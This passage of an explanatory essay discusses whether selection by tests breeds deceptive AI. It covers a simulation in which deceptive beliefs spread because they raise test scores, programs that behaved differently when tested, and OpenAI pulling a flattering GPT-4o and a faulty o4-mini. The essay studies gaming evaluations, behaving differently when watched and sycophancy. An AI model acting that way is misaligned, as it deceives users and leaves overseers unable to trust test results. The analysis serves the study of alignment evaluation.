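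Improving the test over time, so that scores tracked true value more closely, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered the models' test scores, which Eicher calls an economically destructive choice. But fitness in the simulation is just the test score, so the drop may only mean that deception raised scores less than before. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs, on its own, lowered the models' true value.

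The best result came from combining better evaluation, changing questions and random mutation, which supplied new beliefs to select from. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, true value rose, and test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary. The simulation may understate the difficulty, because its models can't distinguish a test from ordinary use, whereas Ofria's programs in effect could.

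On the other side, Boudry cites an argument by the writer Will Rinehart that competition is pushing AI companies towards better alignment, because newer models do better on alignment tests. He calls this "domestication working as advertised". But models would also score higher if they had only become better at passing the tests, so evidence from ordinary use is needed to tell whether their alignment has improved.

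OpenAI has sometimes selected on such evidence. Its automated monitoring led it to withdraw a version of o4-mini in less than a week, much as Ofria deleted programs for what they did outside the test. But such monitoring finds only the faults that people have chosen to count, and OpenAI reconsidered the flattering version of GPT-4o only because the public complained.
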